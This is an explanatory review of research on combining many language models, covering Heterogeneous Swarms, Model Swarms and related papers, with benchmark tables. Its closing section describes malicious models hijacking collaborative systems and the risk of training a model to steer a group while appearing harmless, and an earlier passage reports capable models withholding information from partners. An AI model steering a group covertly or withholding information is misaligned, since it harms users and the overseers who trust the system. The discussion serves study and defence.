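A pool of ten different experts did 89% better than a pool with one expert repeated ten times, and accuracy rose steadily as the pools became more diverse. As in the diversity test for Model Swarms, the weight search cannot move identical copies. The role-step can still try different graphs, but every position holds the same model. The 89% gain therefore combines the benefits of having different experts and a working weight search.

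A more varied pool is also more likely to contain an expert that already suits the task. If the repeated expert was bad at mathematics, adding a good one would raise the score on GSM8k even if the two exchanged nothing useful. Since all ten experts are versions of Gemma-7B, the test cannot show whether mixing architectures would help further, a gap that Biju and Fackelman also point out.

Going from two models to ten improved performance by 27.1%. But a ten-model system also makes five times as many calls per question, so some of the gain could come from the extra calls, regardless of which models make them. The fixed chain and star are useful comparisons because they also use many calls, and Heterogeneous Swarms beat both on all 12 datasets. Model Swarms' smaller deficits against Heterogeneous Swarms are impressive because it makes only one call per question.

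In another test, a group of weaker experts outperformed the best single expert. This would be useful to someone who has several mediocre models and no access to a good one. However, the search both connects the weaker experts and adapts their weights to the task, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the connections.

### Fewer arrows

Feng and colleagues tried two ways of making the graphs sparser. One removes arrows after the search if their values fall below a threshold. The other adds an L1 penalty during the search, which lowers a matrix's score in proportion to the size of its entries. According to Biju and Fackelman, the penalty made the systems 12.8% faster with little loss of accuracy, while the threshold gave larger speedups but reduced accuracy more.

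Removing an arrow shortens one model's input and may let two models run at the same time, but both models still have to run. The time saved therefore depends on which arrows are removed, and is likely to be larger when one of them was on the longest path.

It is unclear why the penalty should remove arrows. In G-decode, smaller entries make the probabilities of a new model's arrows more equal, but the model still sends one arrow on average.

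### Small models from 2024

Google released Gemma-7B in February 2024, when a model with seven billion weights was already small. After the search, ten of these models together solved 48.1% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8k. Leading models in 2026 solve almost all of them. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with experts based on Mistral-7B, and the results again favoured their method. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on something specific to Gemma, but Mistral-7B is about the same size and age.

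Weak models leave a lot of room for improvement because they make many errors that another weak model can catch, like the nonexistent connection in the shortest-path example. Stronger models make fewer such errors, and those that remain may be harder for similar models to catch. But weak models are bad at judging conflicting answers, and a stronger model in the last position might make better use of what the others write. Experiments with 7B models cannot show which of these effects is larger.

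## How does the method fit Feng's case for many collaborating models, and does that case hold?

On the day Feng posted Heterogeneous Swarms, he also posted *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, a position paper that makes the general case for multi-LLM systems. In it, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a single general-purpose model underrepresents data, skills and people. The final version appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a large conference on language technology.

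### What one model leaves out

A model learns from a fixed snapshot of text, which goes out of date, contains little of most dialects, and should leave out private records. The evidence on skills is that three different models led three well-known leaderboards in November 2024. As for people, a model tends to reproduce the majority views in its training text, and a small, fairly uniform group of developers decides how to train it.

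Feng and colleagues argue against simply training the model further, because frequent retraining is expensive and training a model on one skill can damage others. Retrieval, which adds outside documents to the prompt, helps only if the model uses them well. Companies also have little reason to serve groups that bring in little profit. Feng and colleagues concede that a future single model might overcome these problems.

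The argument about skills is the weakest part. If different models lead different leaderboards, that is a reason to pick the right model for each task, but it does not show that models do better together. A single newer model could also lead all three. Better models would do less to weaken the argument about private data. A hospital that is not allowed to share its records can still train a small model on them and let it work with a larger one, however good the larger one becomes. But the hospital could also run a general model on its own machines and give it the records through retrieval.

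Many groups could instead contribute data to one shared model. Feng and colleagues prefer collaboration between finished models because people already share those. The Hugging Face platform had over 2.1 million in October 2025, though that number overstates the variety because many shared models are adaptations of a few base models.

### Four levels of collaboration

The position paper sorts multi-LLM methods by what the models exchange.

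| Level | How the models combine | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | A router picks one model, or a weak model passes hard questions to a stronger one | Ability to send questions | Third highest |
| Text | Models read one another's output | Ability to send questions | Highest |
| Logit | The system combines the models' scores for each possible next token | Next-token scores, usually over a shared vocabulary | Second highest |
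| Weight | The system merges or searches the models' weights | The weights, usually with a shared architecture | Lowest |

Heterogeneous Swarms works at two of these levels, text and weights. Because its models collaborate through text, the finished system has to run several of them on every question. But later models can correct earlier ones, which is impossible once a method has merged the models into one.

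### Better answers and fairer representation

Feng argues that several collaborating models answer better than one, and that they reflect more people's values and give more people a part in building AI. Feng had already connected these two claims in *Modular Pluralism* (2024), written with Taylor Sorensen and five others. It applied multi-LLM collaboration to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI reflect many sets of values, including conflicting ones.

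The experiments on Heterogeneous Swarms test only the performance claim. One of the 12 datasets, Normad, covers social norms in different cultures, but a system can know a culture's norms even if nobody from that culture helped build it. In these experiments, one team made all ten experts from one base model.

The search could work against minorities, because it maximizes an average. Suppose 80% of the development questions reflect one community's norms and 20% another's. A change that raises accuracy by 5 points on the larger group and lowers it by 15 on the smaller one improves the average by 1 point, so the search will favour it. A different utility function, such as each system's score on the group it serves worst, could prevent this.

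### A wider comparison of methods

The MoCo library allows a broader test of the performance claim. In a paper released in January 2026 and revised in October, Feng and colleagues tested most of the library's methods on 11 datasets in six domains. They used two pools of three models each, one of experts fine-tuned on different data and the other of general-purpose models with different architectures. Collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings, only modestly more than the roughly half expected by chance if collaboration made no difference.

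Heterogeneous Swarms did better than that and won in 11 of its 12 settings:

| Domain | Experts: best single | Experts: Heterogeneous Swarms | General models: best single | General models: Heterogeneous Swarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.588 | 0.633 | 0.504 | 0.610 |
| Mathematics | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.834 | 0.884 |
| Reasoning | 0.418 | 0.448 | 0.413 | 0.528 |
| Safety | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.495 | 0.537 |
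| Code | 0.553 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.728 |
| Instruction following | 1.387 | 0.331 | 8.402 | 9.764 |
| Average, rescaled | 0.549 | 0.563 | 0.582 | 0.662 |

The instruction-following scores come from a reward model, a program trained to rate answers, and have no fixed range.

With the general models, Heterogeneous Swarms had the second-highest average of the methods tested in all six domains, behind LLM Blender, which ranks the models' answers and has another model merge the best ones. With the experts, Heterogeneous Swarms was far behind Model Swarms, which averaged 0.729. Feng and colleagues name four methods as the best overall, including Model Swarms but not Heterogeneous Swarms.

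MoCo runs only the role-step, and with three models it had few graphs to search. The gap between its results and those of Model Swarms suggests that, for these experts, changing the weights mattered more than arranging the models.

### Thirty-two models from many laboratories

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, went further towards the second claim by using models that other people had made. They contacted 236 researchers, obtained 61 models and kept the 32 that did best on held-out questions. They then used 14 methods to combine between 2 and 32 of them. The models average 5.3 billion parameters.

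Across 15 tasks in five domains, the best systems beat the strongest conventional model by a reported average of 15.42%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.09% to 21.13%. The rivals included Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.38 times as many parameters as the 32 models put together. The gains vary greatly by domain:

| Domain | Best collaborative system | Strongest conventional model | Relative gain |
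|---|---|---|---|
| General question answering | 0.813 | 0.785 | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 0.797 | 0.757 | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 0.370 | 0.348 | 6.3% |
| Safety | 0.690 | 0.566 | 21.9% |
| Instruction following | 12.22 | 8.36 | 46.2% |

The last percentage means little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but cut the gain from 46% to 21%. The gains in the other four domains average about 9%. Even that figure is inflated, because the best method differs by domain and was chosen after the results were known.

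Extra computing does not seem to explain the advantage. Llama 3.1 405B still lost to the three best methods when given comparable computing to revise or extend its answers. Fine-tuning it on the tasks' training data narrowed the gap in some domains but did not close it. However, the comparison uses models from about 2024, chosen to match the age of the contributed ones. It shows that many small models could beat a large one of their own generation, but not that they could match the leading models of 2026.

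The paper also helps address the doubt that, in the earlier collaborative-gain result, systems might have solved "impossible" questions just by trying again. Here, collaborative systems solved over 15% of the problems that all 32 models had failed. Sampling the strongest single model 32 times solved only 0.8% to 3.7% of them, depending on the dataset. Repeated attempts by one model therefore explain little of the effect, though a stricter test would also resample the other 31 models.

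Heterogeneous Swarms again ran without its weight step, and the results were mixed. It scored 0.788 on general question answering against 0.785 for the strongest conventional model, a difference that chance could easily explain. Feng and colleagues call the method "the most expensive to optimize without a corresponding gain". With eight models it took 16 seconds per question, compared with 4 for Model Swarms.

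It did much better on tests of human diversity. On CulturalBench, which asks about customs in different regions, it scored 0.686, the highest of the methods reported, compared with 0.648 for the best large conventional model. It also had the highest reward score on open-ended questions from real users. On Value Kaleidoscope, which tests whether a model recognizes the values at stake in a situation, it scored 0.657, above Llama 3.1 405B (0.563) but below Model Swarms (0.773). These results support the idea that a mixed group of models knows more about different cultures and values, but they don't show that people from those cultures would feel better represented.

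### Does diversity do the work?

To separate the effect of diversity from that of computing, Feng and colleagues built systems of eight models and changed only which models were included. Averaged across four methods, including Heterogeneous Swarms, the most diverse pool scored 18.8% higher than the least diverse when diversity meant models from more countries, 18.0% higher when it meant models from more institutions, and 14.5% higher when it meant fewer repeated models. When they ranked random pools by how much the models' answers differed, the gain was only 3.8%.

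The small figure may be the most informative, because it comes from directly measuring differences in behaviour. Replacing one university's model with another's also changes how good the pool is at the tasks, so the larger figures may partly reflect quality. But the random pools differed less from one another than the hand-picked ones did, so a large effect was less likely.

### Who builds the system

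The project shows that a group can combine models from many laboratories without collecting anyone's training data. It is a more limited example of shared control. The contributors are all academic researchers, with the largest group at the University of Washington, and they contributed by agreeing to the use of existing models. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they assembled and ran the systems themselves.

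They argue that contributors keep some leverage because each model stays separate and its owner can withdraw it. But this argument fits poorly with Model Swarms, the most successful method, which produces a single model and here started from distilled copies of the contributed models. Removing one contributor would require a new search without that contributor's copy.

A graph of unchanged models keeps their contributions separate, so one can see which model wrote what. The full version of Heterogeneous Swarms loses part of this advantage because its weight-step mixes the models' weights. The role-step alone therefore fits the political argument best, but it uses more compute per answer than Model Swarms and usually performs worse.

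### Do strong models still need partners?

Collaboration may help less as single models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), using 260 configurations on six benchmarks. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The single agent's own performance best predicted whether a team would help.

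*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a preprint by Kim, Gu and colleagues, reported that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of validation cases on two benchmarks, one for software repairs and one for command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

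The kind of task matters as well. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, because agents could research different sources in parallel. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 0.568. The worst team scored 0.170. One agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns, while a team split this into separate jobs and used its budget on messages.

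The published results for Heterogeneous Swarms follow a similar pattern. The average absolute gain was 0.053 on the seven datasets where the best rival scored below 0.45, and 0.022 on the other five. This is only a hint, because there are just 12 datasets, some of them tiny, and the rivals include systems of several models. But it is a reason to expect smaller gains when the member models are stronger.

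However, these experiments do not directly test Feng's case. The 260 configurations pair each model with each kind of team, so all members of a team run the same model, and nobody adapts their weights. Much other work on AI teams also gives several copies of one model different instructions. Such a team's success is evidence for collaboration, but not for diversity or decentralized development, because one company can supply every member.

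Strong models can also cooperate poorly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* compares eight models that were all told to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though sharing it had no downside for them. Heterogeneous Swarms avoids the simplest version of this problem because the program automatically passes a model's output along every arrow, but that output can still leave out information the next model needs.

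### Choosing and training good partners

If capable models are not automatically good partners, a model's own test scores may be a poor guide to whether it belongs in a group. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured this across five pools, 12 datasets and 12 collaboration methods, including Heterogeneous Swarms. They estimate a model's contribution by removing it:

$$\hat\phi_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

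Here *v*(*N*) is the score of the full group *N*, and the second term is the score without model *i*. If a group scores 80% with a model and 74% without it, the model contributes 6 points.

Collaboration raised performance by 11.5 points on average. But in 12 of 15 combinations of pool and type of method, a model's individual score had no significant relationship with its contribution to the collaboration. These 12 included all nine combinations from the three pools of larger or more capable models.

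Some of this is due to the measure. If two models know the same facts, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even when the group needs one of them. Each contribution is also a difference between two noisy scores, and the noise hides weak relationships. Still, given this result, filling a group from the top of a leaderboard is risky. The result also supports Feng's view that a model with unimpressive scores may be worth including.

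Feng and colleagues then trained a model to collaborate better. They grouped Qwen 3.6 27B with three larger models, which they left unchanged, and rewarded it when the group's final answer was good. Ideally, the reward would subtract the score the other models would have gotten without Qwen. The training method makes this unnecessary because it compares several runs on the same question and subtracts their average reward, which cancels any deduction that is the same for every run. The other models therefore never have to be run without Qwen.

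The trained model gave the best group result in 21 of 24 tests and improved the group by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average, depending on the collaboration method. Ordinary training for correct solo answers sometimes hurt the group's performance. In one case it raised the model's own score by 6.2 points and lowered the group's by 3.6. The trained model also improved a Heterogeneous Swarms graph, which was not used in its training, by 6.3 points on writing fast code for graphics processors and 2.1 on ranking genes.

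This resembles the weight-step in that both adapt a model according to the group's performance, but it uses gradients and needs access to only one member's weights, so the others can be company models behind an API. With GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 as partners, training raised the group's score on the graphics-processor task from 0.174 to 0.254. This is evidence that a small, specially trained model can improve a group of much stronger ones, though the score on the gene-ranking task rose only from 0.044 to 0.055.

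### One bad member

An open system must also handle biased or malicious models. Feng and colleagues warn in the MoCo paper that someone with an agenda could use one component to influence a whole system. In a graph, a false statement from an early model can reach every model downstream, and a bad model in the last position controls the answer.

Feng and colleagues measured the danger by replacing two of eight contributed models with models trained to do harm. With prompt routing, in which a language model reads descriptions of the models and picks one to answer, accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.190 on a test of truthfulness and from 0.858 to 0.457 on science questions. The router chose a malicious model for 82% to 93% of questions, although malicious models made up only a quarter of the pool. Two methods that combine all the models' answers had no comparable drop.

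That test did not include Heterogeneous Swarms. Its search offers some protection, because a graph that relies on a harmful model should score badly on the development set. But the search would miss a model that behaves well on the development questions and badly on others, and the weight-step could spread that model's weights to the other models.

Checking each model alone may not be enough either. In *Compositional RL*, Feng and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for its effect on the group could also train a malicious model to steer the group while appearing harmless on its own.
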